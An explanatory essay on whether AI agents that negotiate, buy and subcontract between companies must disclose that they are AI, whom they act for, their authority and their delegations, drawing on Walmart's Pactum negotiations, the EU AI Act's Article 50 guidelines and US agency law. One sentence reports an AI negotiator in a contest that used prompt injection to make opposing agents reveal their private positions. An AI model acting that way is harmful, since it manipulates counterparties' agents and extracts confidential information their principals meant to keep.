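# Should AI agents that negotiate, buy and subcontract say that they are AI, and to whom?

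## What AI agents do between companies, and what they could disclose

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions towards a goal, such as sending offers or placing orders, without a person approving each step. Some companies now use AI agents in procurement, which means buying the goods and services a business needs. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The counterparty is the other organisation involved, including its staff and any agents it uses.

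A salesperson at the counterparty may therefore be emailing with software without knowing it. She may also not know which company the software works for, how much it is allowed to commit that company to, or whether another firm's software has taken over part of the job. People disagree about how much of this an agent should tell her or anyone else.

In an invented example, a maker of industrial pumps gives an AI agent the job of buying metal castings. The agent may buy up to 5,000 castings at no more than 40 euros each, so its order limit is 200,000 euros. It emails the sales manager of a foundry and signs as "Marta". Later the foundry's own AI sales agent takes over from the manager, and the two agents bargain. Once they have a deal, the pump maker's agent hands the freight booking to a logistics company's agent. Nobody at the pump maker approves the individual messages.

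### From supplier search to order

People do most of their work before the software sends its first message. *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions* (Kahn, 2021) describes how Pactum, a Californian company that sells negotiating software to large buyers, prepares for a negotiation. Pactum's specialists ask the customer what it wants on price, delivery, payment dates and quality guarantees. They then ask which of these it would trade against each other and what it would refuse to accept. The answers limit the concessions the software may make.

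The agent then looks for suppliers in the company's own records or further afield, and has to find the right person to contact at each firm. This is harder than it sounds, and Pactum's product page *Capture savings* lists the automatic checking and rerouting of contacts as a separate step. Next, the agent sends out a specification and asks for a price and a delivery date. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that the shipping group Maersk has used AI to obtain freight quotes automatically where it had none.

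Besides pushing the price down, bargaining can find terms that benefit both companies. Suppose Marta and the foundry have agreed on 39 euros a casting, with payment after 60 days. The pump maker borrows at 6% a year, so paying a month earlier costs it half a percent of the price, or about 20 cents a casting. The foundry is smaller and borrows at 12%, so being paid a month earlier is worth 39 cents to it. Any discount between 20 and 39 cents in return for payment after 30 days leaves both companies better off. The agent can find that swap only if it learns what the foundry cares about. Pactum's chatbot, as Kahn describes it, therefore asks questions that prompt the supplier to reveal its preferences. It then looks for the deal that is worth most to the buyer among those the supplier will find satisfactory. Information flows mainly from the supplier to the buyer, which keeps its own limits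 private.

If the foundry will not go below 41 euros, the agent has no authority to agree. Pactum's system passes anything outside the limits to a human buyer. If the price is within the limits, the next step depends on how much the company has delegated to the software. Revilla and Saenz distinguish three stages. At the assisted stage, the software drafts contracts and flags risks but does not deal with suppliers or other outsiders. A semi-autonomous system can accept pre-approved clauses or adjust prices within set limits, while people make the critical decisions; at Maersk, a human expert approves the final agreement. A fully autonomous system, such as Marta, handles the negotiation from opening to signature.

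The agent may also pass part of its task to another agent, called a sub-agent. IBM's *AI agents in procurement* describes systems in which several agents each perform one subtask and a layer of software coordinates them. Outsiders have little reason to care how the agents split the work when they all belong to the same company, but the freight agent in the castings example belongs to a different one.

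### Walmart's supplier negotiations

The best-documented real case is Walmart, which uses Pactum's chatbot to negotiate with suppliers. *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart*, published by the Association for Supply Chain Management, gives the results of the first pilot, in Canada. Walmart chose suppliers of goods and services it doesn't resell, such as fleet services, shopping carts and other shop equipment. These accounts were too small to justify a buyer's time, and Walmart already had accurate data on their payment terms. The chatbot proposed standard terms, and suppliers could make counteroffers at their own pace.

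Walmart hoped to reach agreement with 20% of the participating suppliers and reached it with 64%, in 11 days on average. It saved 1.5% and extended its payment terms, the time it has to pay an invoice, to 35 days on average. It then took the system to the United States, Chile and South Africa, where the share of suppliers that agreed rose to 68% and average savings rose to 3%. The limits covered payment, contract termination and the growth of the supplier's business with Walmart.

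Gizmodo's 2023 article *Walmart Uses AI to Negotiate Shopping Cart Prices With Suppliers* also gives the 68% figure, which it attributes to Darren Carithers, a Walmart senior vice-president. Gizmodo describes it as a share of suppliers, whereas ASCM specifies participating suppliers. If only some of the suppliers Walmart approached took part, the share of all those approached is lower.

Other figures come from the vendor, Pactum. FOX Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* attributes the figure of 2,000 simultaneous negotiations to Pactum. Pactum's *Can AI Really Negotiate?* (April 2026) put the system's capacity at 10,000 and its fastest deal at 87 seconds. Pactum's co-founder Martin Rand told Kahn in 2021 that a large customer gained 2.8% to 6.8% in profitability on each supplier deal. That is well above Walmart's 1.5% savings in Canada, though the two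 measures are not quite the same. In Chain Store Age, Pactum calculated that the world's 500 largest companies could gain $200 billion to $500 billion from millions of small supplier contracts. At the time of Kahn's article, Pactum charged for a licence plus either a share of the first-year gains or a fee per successful negotiation, so it had a strong incentive to present the gains as large.

Walmart has probably expanded its use of AI negotiation since then. In 2023, according to Gizmodo, it had not yet let the chatbot negotiate for goods on its shelves. In 2025, Revilla and Saenz described Walmart using AI to settle, without human approval, replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items. Procurement Magazine (2026) reported in July that Walmart was using Pactum at scale for payment terms and price discounts.

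The case is less useful as a test of disclosure than its fame suggests, because Walmart's suppliers seem to have known that they were dealing with a bot. Three in four reportedly told Walmart that they preferred it to a human, and Carithers compared it to self-checkout. The suppliers also knew which company they were selling to, though they could not see the limits of the bot's authority. Marta's foundry starts with much less information than they had.

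### How many companies do this

As far as anyone has measured, few companies use AI agents for procurement. The research firm Gartner (2026) told a supply-chain conference in May that only a small minority of procurement departments were actively pursuing agentic AI, its term for systems of several agents that automate whole workflows. Gartner attributed this to the gap between what vendors demonstrate and what the systems do reliably. It also warned against "agent-washing", which means selling ordinary software as agents.

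Few companies in a Gartner survey had the internal rules in place. The survey, from March and April 2026, covered 213 procurement executives at organisations with at least $500 million in annual revenue. *Cost is where AI delivers the least value in procurement* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 18% had fully defined when AI may operate on its own and when a human must approve, the lowest score among the seven changes Gartner asked about.

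Other evidence supports this, though each piece has limits. CNews' *Бизнес использует ИИ в закупках, но не готов доверить ему выбор поставщиков* (July 2026) reported that more than 75% of companies were not considering handing AI the full purchasing cycle, but the figure comes from Russia. Gartner (2025) found that 15% of 360 IT application leaders were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents. That survey dates from May and June 2025, which is old for this field, and the 15% includes leaders who were only considering such agents. Walton College of Business' *Bridging the AI Gap* summarises research by Remko van Hoek, who surveyed purchasing professionals at workshops and found generally low adoption. The futurologist Magnus Lindkvist, who works with companies in many countries, told Business Leader's *Agentic commerce* in September 2026 that he saw only "a mild interest"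 in letting agents haggle with each other.

Larger figures usually cover a broader range of AI use. Revilla and Saenz cite a Gartner prediction that half of all companies will use AI-powered tools to help negotiate supplier contracts by 2027, but that half would include companies whose tools only draft clauses for human negotiators.

None of these figures is a count of agents that bargain with outsiders. Such a count would probably show that a few very large buyers use them and almost no one else does. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) names Walmart, Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone as running AI negotiators at scale. But one such buyer can approach thousands of suppliers at once, so the share of suppliers that have dealt with an agent could be much higher than the share of buyers that have one.

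For now the agents mostly handle minor purchases. *Brave new procurement deals* (Herold, Heller and colleagues, 2025) places the first AI negotiating tools in "non-critical" spending. Bargaining with software on both sides is newer. *The Invisible Handshake* (McCrea, 2025) described it as just taking shape, also for low-level deals. An order for 200,000 euros' worth of castings is fairly ambitious by comparison.

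### Four things to disclose

An agent, or the company behind it, can disclose four separate things. In the castings example they would read roughly like this:

| Kind of disclosure | What the foundry would learn |
|---|---|
| AI nature | "Marta" is an AI system |
| Principal | She acts for the pump maker |
| Authority | She may place orders of up to 200,000 euros |
| Delegation | Another company's agent will book the freight |

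An agent can disclose any one of these without the others. An email that opens with "I am an AI purchasing assistant" and leaves out the company's name discloses that the sender is an AI but hides its principal. If the agent writes from the pump maker's own address and signs as "Marta, Purchasing", it identifies the company but hides that it is an AI.

Authority is the awkward thing to disclose, because the same limit that tells the foundry whether an order will stand can also reveal the buyer's bargaining position. If the foundry learns that Marta's order limit is 200,000 euros, it can divide that by the 5,000 castings in the enquiry and find that Marta can pay up to 40 euros each. A more careful pump maker would confirm only that Marta can place binding orders, or would quote a round figure well above the real limit at which a person has to sign, if it were willing to set its internal rules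 that way. Business Leader, reporting from a Mastercard event, argues that all parties to an agent's transaction will need to see its permissions and instructions. That is reasonable for a card payment at a fixed price, but in a negotiation it would show the foundry the most the pump maker can pay.

The foundry may want to know whose lorry is coming and who arranged it. The pump maker may want to know too, because its agent has just given a delivery address and a shipping date to a company that nobody in its purchasing department chose.

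### Five possible recipients

Arguments about whether an agent should "disclose" often leave out to whom, and the answer changes what a useful disclosure looks like.

The obvious person to tell is the foundry's sales manager, who reads the message while deciding what to offer. A plain sentence is enough to tell her that it comes from an AI.

Telling the sales manager is different from telling her employer, the foundry. The foundry can learn from a clause in a supply contract that the pump maker buys through AI agents, and she may never hear of it. If she is the only one who knows and she leaves for another job, the foundry may have no record of it.

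When the foundry's sales agent takes over, the recipient is software, and a disclosure at the foot of an email may have no effect on it. The agent needs the disclosure in a form it can process and some way to check whether it is true.

The pump maker itself may not know that its agent signs with a woman's name or has passed the freight booking on. It may not even have decided what the agent is allowed to do. If only 18% of large procurement departments have fully defined when AI may act alone, many of the others would struggle to tell a supplier accurately what their agent is authorized to do, even if they wanted to.

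The last possible recipient is a regulator or auditor, who typically gets involved months later and took no part in the conversation. An auditor needs records of which agent did what, and under whose instructions, so a first email saying that the sender is an AI is of little use.

### Why companies are not consumers

Much of the public argument about bots that pass for people concerns consumers, such as someone who chats on a company's website and believes a human is typing. Dealings between companies differ in several ways, some of which strengthen the case for disclosure and some of which weaken it.

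Both sides are professionals. The foundry's sales manager negotiates for a living, expects the other side to hold things back, and can ask who she is dealing with or walk away, which weakens the case for protecting her. But the two sides may still be unequal. The suppliers in Walmart's pilot were minor accounts for a very large customer, and ASCM notes that less flexible terms may be unfair to them. A teaching case on Walmart and Maersk from Thunderbird, a business school, records difficulties in maintaining supplier relationships as well as gains in efficiency.

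Companies also tend to deal with each other repeatedly under standing contracts, so they can agree on disclosure once, in writing, before any agent sends a message. Revilla and Saenz recommend similar safeguards, covering the parties' obligations to disclose the use of AI, how it operates and what happens to each side's data. They consider these safeguards especially important between businesses, where regulation may be less defined. But a standing contract can't cover a first approach to a stranger, which is how Marta and the foundry met.

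Secrecy is also normal. Shoppers usually see the same price, but business prices are often negotiable because neither side knows the other's limit. Sometimes a buyer has good reason to hide even its name, for instance when an order would tip off a competitor about a new product. Agents add a risk because one that holds the highest price its principal will pay can leak it. In a large contest between AI negotiators that PYMNTS describes, one of the strong performers made opposing agents reveal their private positions by using prompt injection, which means planting text that a model treats as an instruction.

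Finally, companies use subcontractors. A consumer chat has two parties, but the castings order already involves three companies, and the logistics company may well pass the load to a haulier whose own software books the driver. What Marta told the foundry's sales manager in the first email can help the person who later complains about a missing pallet only if each company passes it on to the next.

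There are four main positions on what should follow:

- An agent should tell every person it deals with that it is AI and for whom it acts, a duty that European law already imposes in part.
- The counterparty needs to know which company answers for the deal, and it matters much less whether a person or a program wrote the messages.
- An agent should carry a credential, a digitally signed record of whom it acts for and what it may do, which the counterparty's systems can check.
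- The law against deception and the contracts between the companies are enough, and agents need no disclosure duty of their own.

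## The view that every person must be told it is AI and for whom it acts

When "Marta" emails the foundry, the sales manager has to decide how much to reveal, how much to trust the answers and whom to pursue if the order goes wrong. People who hold this view think she can't make these decisions properly unless she knows that Marta is software and works for the pump maker. So they think the agent should tell her both things at the start, whether or not she asks.

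The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has made the most developed case for this view. On 20 July 2026 it published guidelines on the transparency rules in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI (*Annex to the Communication to the Commission*, C(2026) 5054, "the Guidelines").

The Commission argues that people need to know they are dealing with AI to make informed decisions about what it tells them. The sales manager might ask for a human buyer, or for written confirmation before she reserves furnace time. She might also answer more carefully if she knew that the friendly questions about her priorities came from software built to find out what she would concede. With the buyer's name, she can check the company's credit and see whether an existing contract already sets the price.

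The Commission also wants people to match their trust to the source and not rely too heavily on AI. Suppose Marta writes that the pump maker's engineers have approved the alloy. A human buyer who wrote that without asking them would be lying and could lose her job. A language model can produce the same sentence even if nobody has asked the engineers. If the sales manager thinks a person wrote it, she will trust it too much.

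The argument for naming the principal is that somebody delegated authority to the agent and has to answer for what it does. The Commission wants that to be visible. If an order comes from "Marta" at an unnamed company, the foundry doesn't know whom to invoice.

Some of the Commission's other reasons, such as protecting democratic processes from misinformation, have little to do with business negotiations, but its concerns about impersonation and fraud also apply there. The case for disclosure is probably strongest when an agent first contacts a stranger, who can't rely on a contract or earlier dealings to know who is writing.

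### What the law requires

Article 50(1) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are "informed that they are interacting with an AI system" (as reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*). The duty does not apply when it is already obvious that the system is AI, and some law-enforcement systems are also exempt.

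In EU law, a provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority in a professional capacity. A provider can breach Article 50(1) without meaning to deceive anyone, whereas some American bot laws require intent to deceive. The Act binds providers outside the EU if people use their system's output there, so a Californian vendor that sells an agent to negotiate with Italian foundries has to comply.

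The article itself is short. It contains nothing about agents, bargaining or principals, and the Guidelines fill those gaps.

In July the Commission approved only the content of the Guidelines. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), formal adoption would follow once all the translations were ready, and the Guidelines would apply only from then. So on 2 August companies had to obey Article 50 although the Guidelines interpreting it were not yet formally in force. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, offers the text in 23 languages and describes it as adopted, so the Guidelines presumably now apply.

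### Four tests

Article 50(1) applies only if a system meets all four tests in paragraph 30 of the Guidelines. The European Commission's FAQ page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, gives the same four tests in shorter form.

- The software must be an AI system. Ordinary out-of-office replies and rule-based automatic answers don't count.
- The provider must intend it to interact, meaning that a person can send it something and get a response that fits. One exchange is enough, and the AI may start it. An unsolicited request for a quote qualifies if the agent can deal with the answer.
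- The interaction must be direct, so the AI itself communicates with the person.
- The other party must be a natural person, the legal term for a human being as opposed to a company. The FAQ expressly includes professionals.

The directness test excludes much business correspondence. If a buyer at the pump maker has AI draft an email, reviews it properly and sends it herself, the foundry's sales manager need not be told that AI was involved. The European Commission adds that companies may not use the mere possibility of human intervention to avoid the duty. If a buyer watches 300 conversations on a dashboard and could step into any of them, the duty still covers those conversations.

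The hard case lies in between, such as a buyer who clicks "approve all" every morning. The Guidelines define proper review for published text on matters of public interest, which a different rule covers, but not for emails. DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026), a law firm's commentary, summarises the standard for published text as requiring a reviewer who is competent to judge the content, has the time and information to do so, and has real authority to change or reject it. A regulator could easily apply the same standard to correspondence, and the buyer's daily click would not meet it.

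Whether the exemption makes sense depends on which of the Commission's reasons one takes most seriously. Having a person check and send the message resolves the worry that nobody stands behind it, but not the worry that the sales manager is facing a machine's bargaining skill.

The Guidelines also leave out back-end exchanges between AI systems, including agents, when nobody intends the output to reach a person. Whether the law should cover them is discussed later.

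### What paragraph 31 adds for agents

Paragraph 31 specifically covers agents that can interact with people while managing correspondence, negotiating or concluding contracts, or making purchases. This describes Marta's job almost exactly. Such agents must tell people that they are artificial and for whom they act, so a company's purchasing agent must name the company.

A vendor often can't predict whom its agent will write to. In that case, the European Commission expects the vendor to build disclosure into the agent's architecture and to instruct the agent to identify itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. This includes contact with a person who represents a company, so there is no general exemption for dealings between businesses, where in practice employees read the email.

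The test for agents is broader than the Act's wording. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* points out that Article 50(1) concerns systems "intended" to interact with people, whereas paragraph 31 concerns agents "capable" of it. A vendor could sell an agent purely for exchanging data with other software and still be bound by the duty if the agent can email a human.

In the castings example, the Guidelines require Marta to tell the foundry that it is AI and for whom it acts, but not what its order limit is or that another company's agent will book the freight. This is slightly strange, because the Commission relies on delegated authority to justify the rule, yet the sales manager finds out only who gave Marta its authority, not how much. Still, disclosing the limit would often reveal the pump maker's highest price to her, so the omission is probably for the best.

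A more serious objection is that buyers sometimes have good commercial reasons for hiding their name, and paragraph 31 makes no exception for them. The pump maker could ask a human broker to collect quotes without naming the company, and Article 50 would not apply. If it gave the same job to an AI agent, the agent would have to name the company. Without disclosure, the foundry would be equally ignorant of who delegated what in both cases. The delegation argument therefore supports a rule for both brokers and agents, or for neither, and the Commission does not explain why agents should face a stricter rule.

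### What counts as telling someone

The Commission does not require any particular wording or technique. Its examples include an AI label at the top of an email and a spoken statement at the start of a call. It also mentions credentials that prove an agent's identity, which EU digital identity wallets might one day hold. But the person must get the information clearly, separately from other text, and no later than the first interaction.

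The Guidelines are more specific about what fails. Applied to the pump maker, paragraphs 36 to 38 come out roughly like this:

| What the pump maker's agent or contract contains | Is it enough to disclose AI nature? |
|---|---|
| A clause in the supply contract about buying through AI agents | No, though it can supplement a notice in the conversation |
| A watermark or metadata in the email | No, because the reader can't see it |
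| The signature "Purchasing Assistant" | No, because a human could hold that title |
| A footer reading "We use AI in some of our services" | No, because it doesn't identify this exchange |
| A note that the message "uses an LLM" (a large language model) | No, because it names a technology without explaining that the correspondent is artificial |
| "I am an AI agent buying castings for" the pump maker, at the top of the first email | Yes, and it names the principal too |

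Under the Guidelines, companies can't settle disclosure once and for all in a standing contract, because the duty is to the person who reads the message.

How often people must be told is less of a burden. The European Commission thinks one prominent notice before the first interaction with each person will usually be enough. If the sales manager brings in a colleague from production planning, the colleague needs a notice too. Riskier settings are likely to need reminders. The Commission's examples include handling complaints and, rather vaguely, situations where people need to stay aware of an agent's actions and keep control over them, which could cover almost any use of a purchasing agent. A cautious vendor would label every email, which adds one line and also informs the colleague.

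An agent must also say that it is AI when someone asks, or when the exchange suggests that the person is confused about this. If the sales manager writes "Sorry, are you new in the purchasing team?", Marta must tell her that it is an AI agent.

### When the AI is obvious

A vendor of purchasing agents might hope to rely on the exception for obvious cases, because its customers' suppliers are professionals who know that companies use AI.

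The test in paragraphs 42 to 45 is based on an imagined person who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. The provider works out who is likely to encounter the system and asks what an average member of that audience would realise. The test is easier to meet for professional audiences, because the European Commission accepts that they may be better informed and more careful than the public. But the provider still has to show that there is "almost no doubt left" in such a person's mind that the system is AI, and someone who knows that agents exist may not recognise one.

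The Commission's examples of obvious cases include coding assistants available only to professional developers, and internal assistants for trained staff, with procurement support named as a possible use. The people using these tools either chose them or were told what they were by the employer who provided them. The foundry's sales manager, by contrast, receives an email from a plausible-sounding stranger in purchasing. She expects such emails to come from humans, so her professional experience may make her less likely to suspect an AI.

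The exception might better fit suppliers who use a dedicated negotiation chatbot, as Walmart's did. If the invitation and the web page both explain that a bot will handle the talks, it may well be obvious that the supplier is dealing with AI by the time anybody types an offer, but by then the company has already disclosed it. The exception seems of very little use to an agent that works by email under a human name.

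### The castings order, message by message

Suppose that the pump maker and the foundry are both in the EU, and that no person at the pump maker reviews Marta's emails.

Marta's first email to the sales manager is a request for a price on 5,000 castings. It meets all four tests, so it has to identify the sender as AI and name the pump maker. An email that disclosed the AI but left out the pump maker's name would satisfy the wording of Article 50(1) but not paragraph 31.

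In the next few emails, Marta and the sales manager discuss payment dates. One notice is probably enough unless she asks or seems confused, or a colleague joins the thread.

Then the foundry's sales agent takes over from the sales manager. If the two agents exchange offers through a software connection and no person is meant to see them, the duty doesn't apply. If the foundry's agent starts answering from the sales manager's mailbox, Marta can't reliably tell that the sales manager has gone. A person is still reasonably likely to read the messages, so Marta should keep identifying itself. The foundry's agent should identify itself to the pump maker for the same reason. The two agents may therefore send each other disclosures that no person reads, which is pointless but takes little effort.

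Marta's order for the castings probably goes to someone at the foundry who schedules production. That scheduler needs her own notice if she has not dealt with Marta before. The order form will name the pump maker anyway, because the foundry needs to know whom to invoice.

Marta sends the freight booking to the logistics company's agent, which by itself is an exchange between machines. But paragraph 31 also covers agents that deal with people through other agents. When the logistics company's agent messages the lorry driver, it therefore has to identify itself as AI and name the person it acts for. The Guidelines don't settle whether that is the logistics company, which runs the agent, or the pump maker, whose freight it is. The logistics company is the natural answer, but it leaves the driver knowing nothing about the pump maker or Marta.

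Finally, Marta reports back to the purchasing department. The European Commission wants agents to say that they are AI to the people who instruct them at key steps such as authorisation and reporting, including when an agent relies on another AI system's output. This is the closest the Guidelines come to requiring agents to disclose delegation. They don't clearly require Marta to report that an outside company's agent now has the delivery address, which is what the purchasing department would most like to know.

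### Who is responsible for "Marta"?

Who made the agent matters a lot when something goes wrong, because Article 50(1) binds the provider, not the deployer.

If the pump maker built the agent and put it into service under its own name, it is both provider and deployer, and the duty is its own. If it bought the agent from a vendor and uses it as supplied, the vendor is the provider. The European Commission's FAQ lists emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, deepfakes, and certain published texts as what deployers must disclose under Article 50, but does not list telling people that they are emailing an AI.

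Suppose the vendor's agent introduces itself as AI by default. Someone at the pump maker finds that suppliers answer faster when the sender has a first name, so they remove the AI label and have the agent sign as "Marta". The duty under Article 50(1) falls on the vendor, not on the pump maker, whose employee decided to mislead the foundry.

The vendor may still be liable. Under the Guidelines, people must get the information throughout the system's life, whoever deploys it. A vendor that sells an agent with an off switch for the AI label would find it hard to argue that it had designed disclosure into the architecture. The vendor's liability is less clear if it offers no such switch and the pump maker uses its own mail software to remove the label. The Guidelines hold providers responsible for the system "as placed on the market or put into service by that provider", which suggests that providers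 are not responsible for everything a customer later does to it.

The pump maker could also become a provider itself. The Guidelines give the example of a company that modifies an existing system, for instance with new training data, and then puts it into service under its own name. Typing "Marta" into a settings page is a much smaller change and is hard to see as creating a new system.

A picture or a voice might change the result. EU law treats AI-generated images, audio and video as deepfakes if they resemble a person who exists or could plausibly exist and would falsely appear authentic, and it requires the deployer to disclose them. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) interprets this as covering realistic AI-generated human personas. The pump maker could therefore have a duty to disclose if it put a synthetic portrait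 next to Marta's signature or gave her a human-sounding voice on the telephone. It would not have that duty if Marta only used text, although the sales manager is just as mistaken about who is writing to her.

Vendors can narrow the gap by contract. *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), by the Irish law firm William Fry, advises companies to agree restrictions on removing marks and labels. Such a term gives the vendor a claim against its customer if the customer removes them, but the foundry is not a party to that contract and would have to rely on other law.

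### Would the duty to name the principal survive in court?

The Guidelines are not binding, as the Commission acknowledges in paragraph 5, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. In May, Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, quoted a warning that uncertainty over disclosure could lead to litigation.

The duty to name the principal looks like the part of this view most open to challenge. Article 50(1) requires only that people be told they are interacting with an AI system. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), which puts the law and the Guidelines in separate columns of a table, attributes the rule on naming the principal to paragraph 31 of the Guidelines.

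The rule also came late in the drafting process. The Commission published a draft on 8 May and invited comments until 3 June (European Commission, *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*, 2026). Paragraph 28 of that draft (European Commission, 2026) dealt with agents in three sentences. It told providers to have an agent disclose itself "as such" wherever it was likely to meet a person, but did not mention principals, contracts or people who represent a company. These first appeared in the July text, after the consultation had closed. The July text also obliged providers to ensure disclosure when somebody asked about the system's nature, which the May draft had only encouraged.

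The rule that an agent must say for whom it acts is isolated even within the final Guidelines. Paragraph 35, which defines what a notice must contain, covers only the fact that the correspondent is AI. The rule does not appear in the FAQ or in the European Commission's press release of 20 July, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), although the release mentions AI agents.

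The legislative history doesn't help the Commission either. Conventus Law, commenting on the May draft, notes that the word "agent" does not occur in the Act, and that the Commission considered adding concepts for agents through the digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, but decided against it. A vendor's lawyer would argue that the Commission can't introduce by guideline what it chose not to propose as law, especially when a fine depends on it.

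In the Commission's favour, the EU court reads laws in the light of their purpose as well as their wording. The purpose here is to let people make informed decisions and judge how far to trust what they are told. As a matter of common sense, learning that you are talking to an AI tells you little until you know whose AI it is. But the Act's recitals, its explanatory preamble, describe this purpose in terms of trust in an AI system's output, which only weakly supports a duty to identify a commercial party.

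A court would probably uphold a requirement that an agent negotiating with people by email disclose that it is AI, since that is direct interaction on any reading. It would probably not uphold a fine imposed solely because an agent that had identified itself as AI did not say for whom it was acting. Whether a court would accept the extension from "intended" to "capable" is harder to predict.

There is also a practical difficulty, because a vendor knows that its product is AI but not on whose behalf each customer will use it. The most it can do is make the company name a compulsory field and block messages until the customer fills it in. If the customer enters a false name, the foundry will be misinformed even though the vendor has done all it can.

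For now, this may have little effect on what vendors do. William Fry expects the Guidelines to shape what supervisors ask for from the start. Adding a company name to a notice is easy, and most buyers want suppliers to know who they are. The most likely challenger is a vendor whose customers pay for anonymity.

### Fines and enforcement so far

Article 99(4)(g), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, allows fines for breaches of Article 50 of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure once turnover passes 500 million euros, so a vendor with 2 billion euros in turnover could be fined up to 60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with 20 million euros in turnover would risk at most 600,000. When setting a fine, authorities must take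 account of the gravity and duration of the breach and whether it was intentional.

The amendments to the Act gave older systems until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output, but from 2 August, with no grace period, agents already on the market had to tell people that they were AI.

National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement. The AI Office, part of the Commission, is responsible when the same company provides both the agent and its underlying general-purpose model. A specialist negotiation vendor that rents its model from a large AI laboratory would therefore normally answer to a national authority. Companies as well as individuals can file complaints, so the foundry itself could report Marta.

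Many member states missed the August 2025 deadline to notify the Commission of their single point of contact. Only eight had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Some national regulators have begun to adopt the Commission's reading. The Slovenian regulator AKOS uses the four tests in its own guidance and treats agents capable of interacting with people as covered.

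No authority appears to have announced a fine or formal case under Article 50(1) between August and early December 2026, so no one has yet tested paragraph 31 against a real purchasing agent. The lack of cases is weak evidence about how strictly the authorities will apply the rule, because four months is a short time for a regulator to investigate.

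## The view that what matters is who is responsible, not whether it is AI

If the pump maker buys 5,000 castings at 39 euros and pays after 60 days, the foundry is in effect lending it 195,000 euros for two months. Before agreeing, the sales manager wants to know which company owes the money, whether it can pay, and whom to sue if it doesn't. People who hold this view think those answers matter far more to her than whether a buyer or a program wrote the emails. They also think the law of agency and contract mostly supplies these answers already, because businesses have dealt through brokers and employees for centuries.

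The European Commission also wants the responsible company to be visible, so the disagreement is over whether agents should disclose that they are AI. Supporters of this view see the pump maker's use of AI as a detail of how it runs its office, like its choice of accounting software.

### Three kinds of principal

American agency law sorts principals by what the other party knows about them. The standard summary of that law is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Courts often follow the Restatement, although it is not a statute.

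The Colorado Supreme Court's *Rocky Mountain Exploration, Inc. v. Davis Graham & Stubbs LLP* (2018) sets out three categories of principal. A principal is disclosed if the other party has notice that the agent acts for someone and of who that is. It is unidentified if the other party has notice that the agent acts for someone but not of who that is. It is undisclosed if the other party has no notice that the agent acts for anyone. Notice includes what a party has reason to know, so the foundry can't ignore a company name in an email address.

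Suppose that a human broker buys the castings, with the pump maker's permission. Under sections 6.01 to 6.03 of the Restatement, what she tells the foundry determines who owes it the money:

| Principal | What the broker tells the foundry | Who owes the price |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | She is buying for the pump maker | The pump maker |
| Unidentified | She is buying for a client | The pump maker and usually the broker too |
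| Undisclosed | Nothing about a client | The broker, and the pump maker unless the contract excludes it |

In the last row, the broker can't escape liability by revealing later that she was only an agent, because the foundry thought it was contracting with her (Open Casebook, *Undisclosed Principal*, 2025).

The law lets a buyer stay unnamed, but the broker's own money is then at risk. Riedl and Desai (2025) argue in *AI Agents and the Law* that these rules encourage agents to share information. A broker who names her client is normally not bound by the contract, so she has good reason to name the client even though the law doesn't require it.

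Courts tolerate hidden buyers partly because the secrecy is useful. A developer who needs ten adjoining plots would pay far too much for the last one if its owner knew about the other nine. The Colorado Supreme Court also relied on the Restatement's claim that most parties decide whether to make a contract based on the price, the other terms and the likelihood that the other side will perform. An undisclosed principal ordinarily doesn't worsen any of these, since the agent is still bound by the contract.

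### A hidden buyer in Colorado

The Colorado case shows how much concealment the law allows between companies. Rocky Mountain Exploration owned a 20% share in oil and gas leases, and its partner Tracker owned the rest. Tracker offered to buy the share, but Rocky Mountain thought the price was too low, and relations worsened. Rocky Mountain then looked for another buyer and sold to Lario.

Lario was buying for Tracker, which would get 75% of what Lario bought. The two had agreed not to tell Rocky Mountain, because they thought it might refuse the deal. Tracker's law firm drafted many of the documents and stripped the metadata from Tracker's files to hide its client's involvement. Lario referred to the firm as its own lawyers, and nobody corrected this. Both sales closed on the same day at the law firm's offices, in separate conference rooms. Tracker later resold the leases at a substantial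 premium, and Rocky Mountain sued when it found out.

The case turned largely on section 6.11(4) of the Restatement. It lets the third party cancel a contract with an agent for an undisclosed principal if two things are true:

- The agent falsely represented that it was not acting for a principal.
- The principal or the agent had notice that the third party would not have dealt with that principal.

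Rocky Mountain lost. The contract mentioned Lario's "other investors or partners", so the majority held that Tracker was unidentified rather than undisclosed, and the section didn't apply. Even if it had applied, Rocky Mountain would still have lost, because nobody had clearly claimed that Lario was acting alone, and an agent doesn't make that claim by keeping quiet. The seller could have asked, or insisted on a clause giving rights only to the companies named in the contract.

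Two justices dissented. They thought the reference to "investors or partners" was ambiguous, noted that the Restatement puts no burden on the third party to inquire, and would have let a jury decide whether the conduct was misleading. Their approach would give more protection to a sales manager who never thought to ask.

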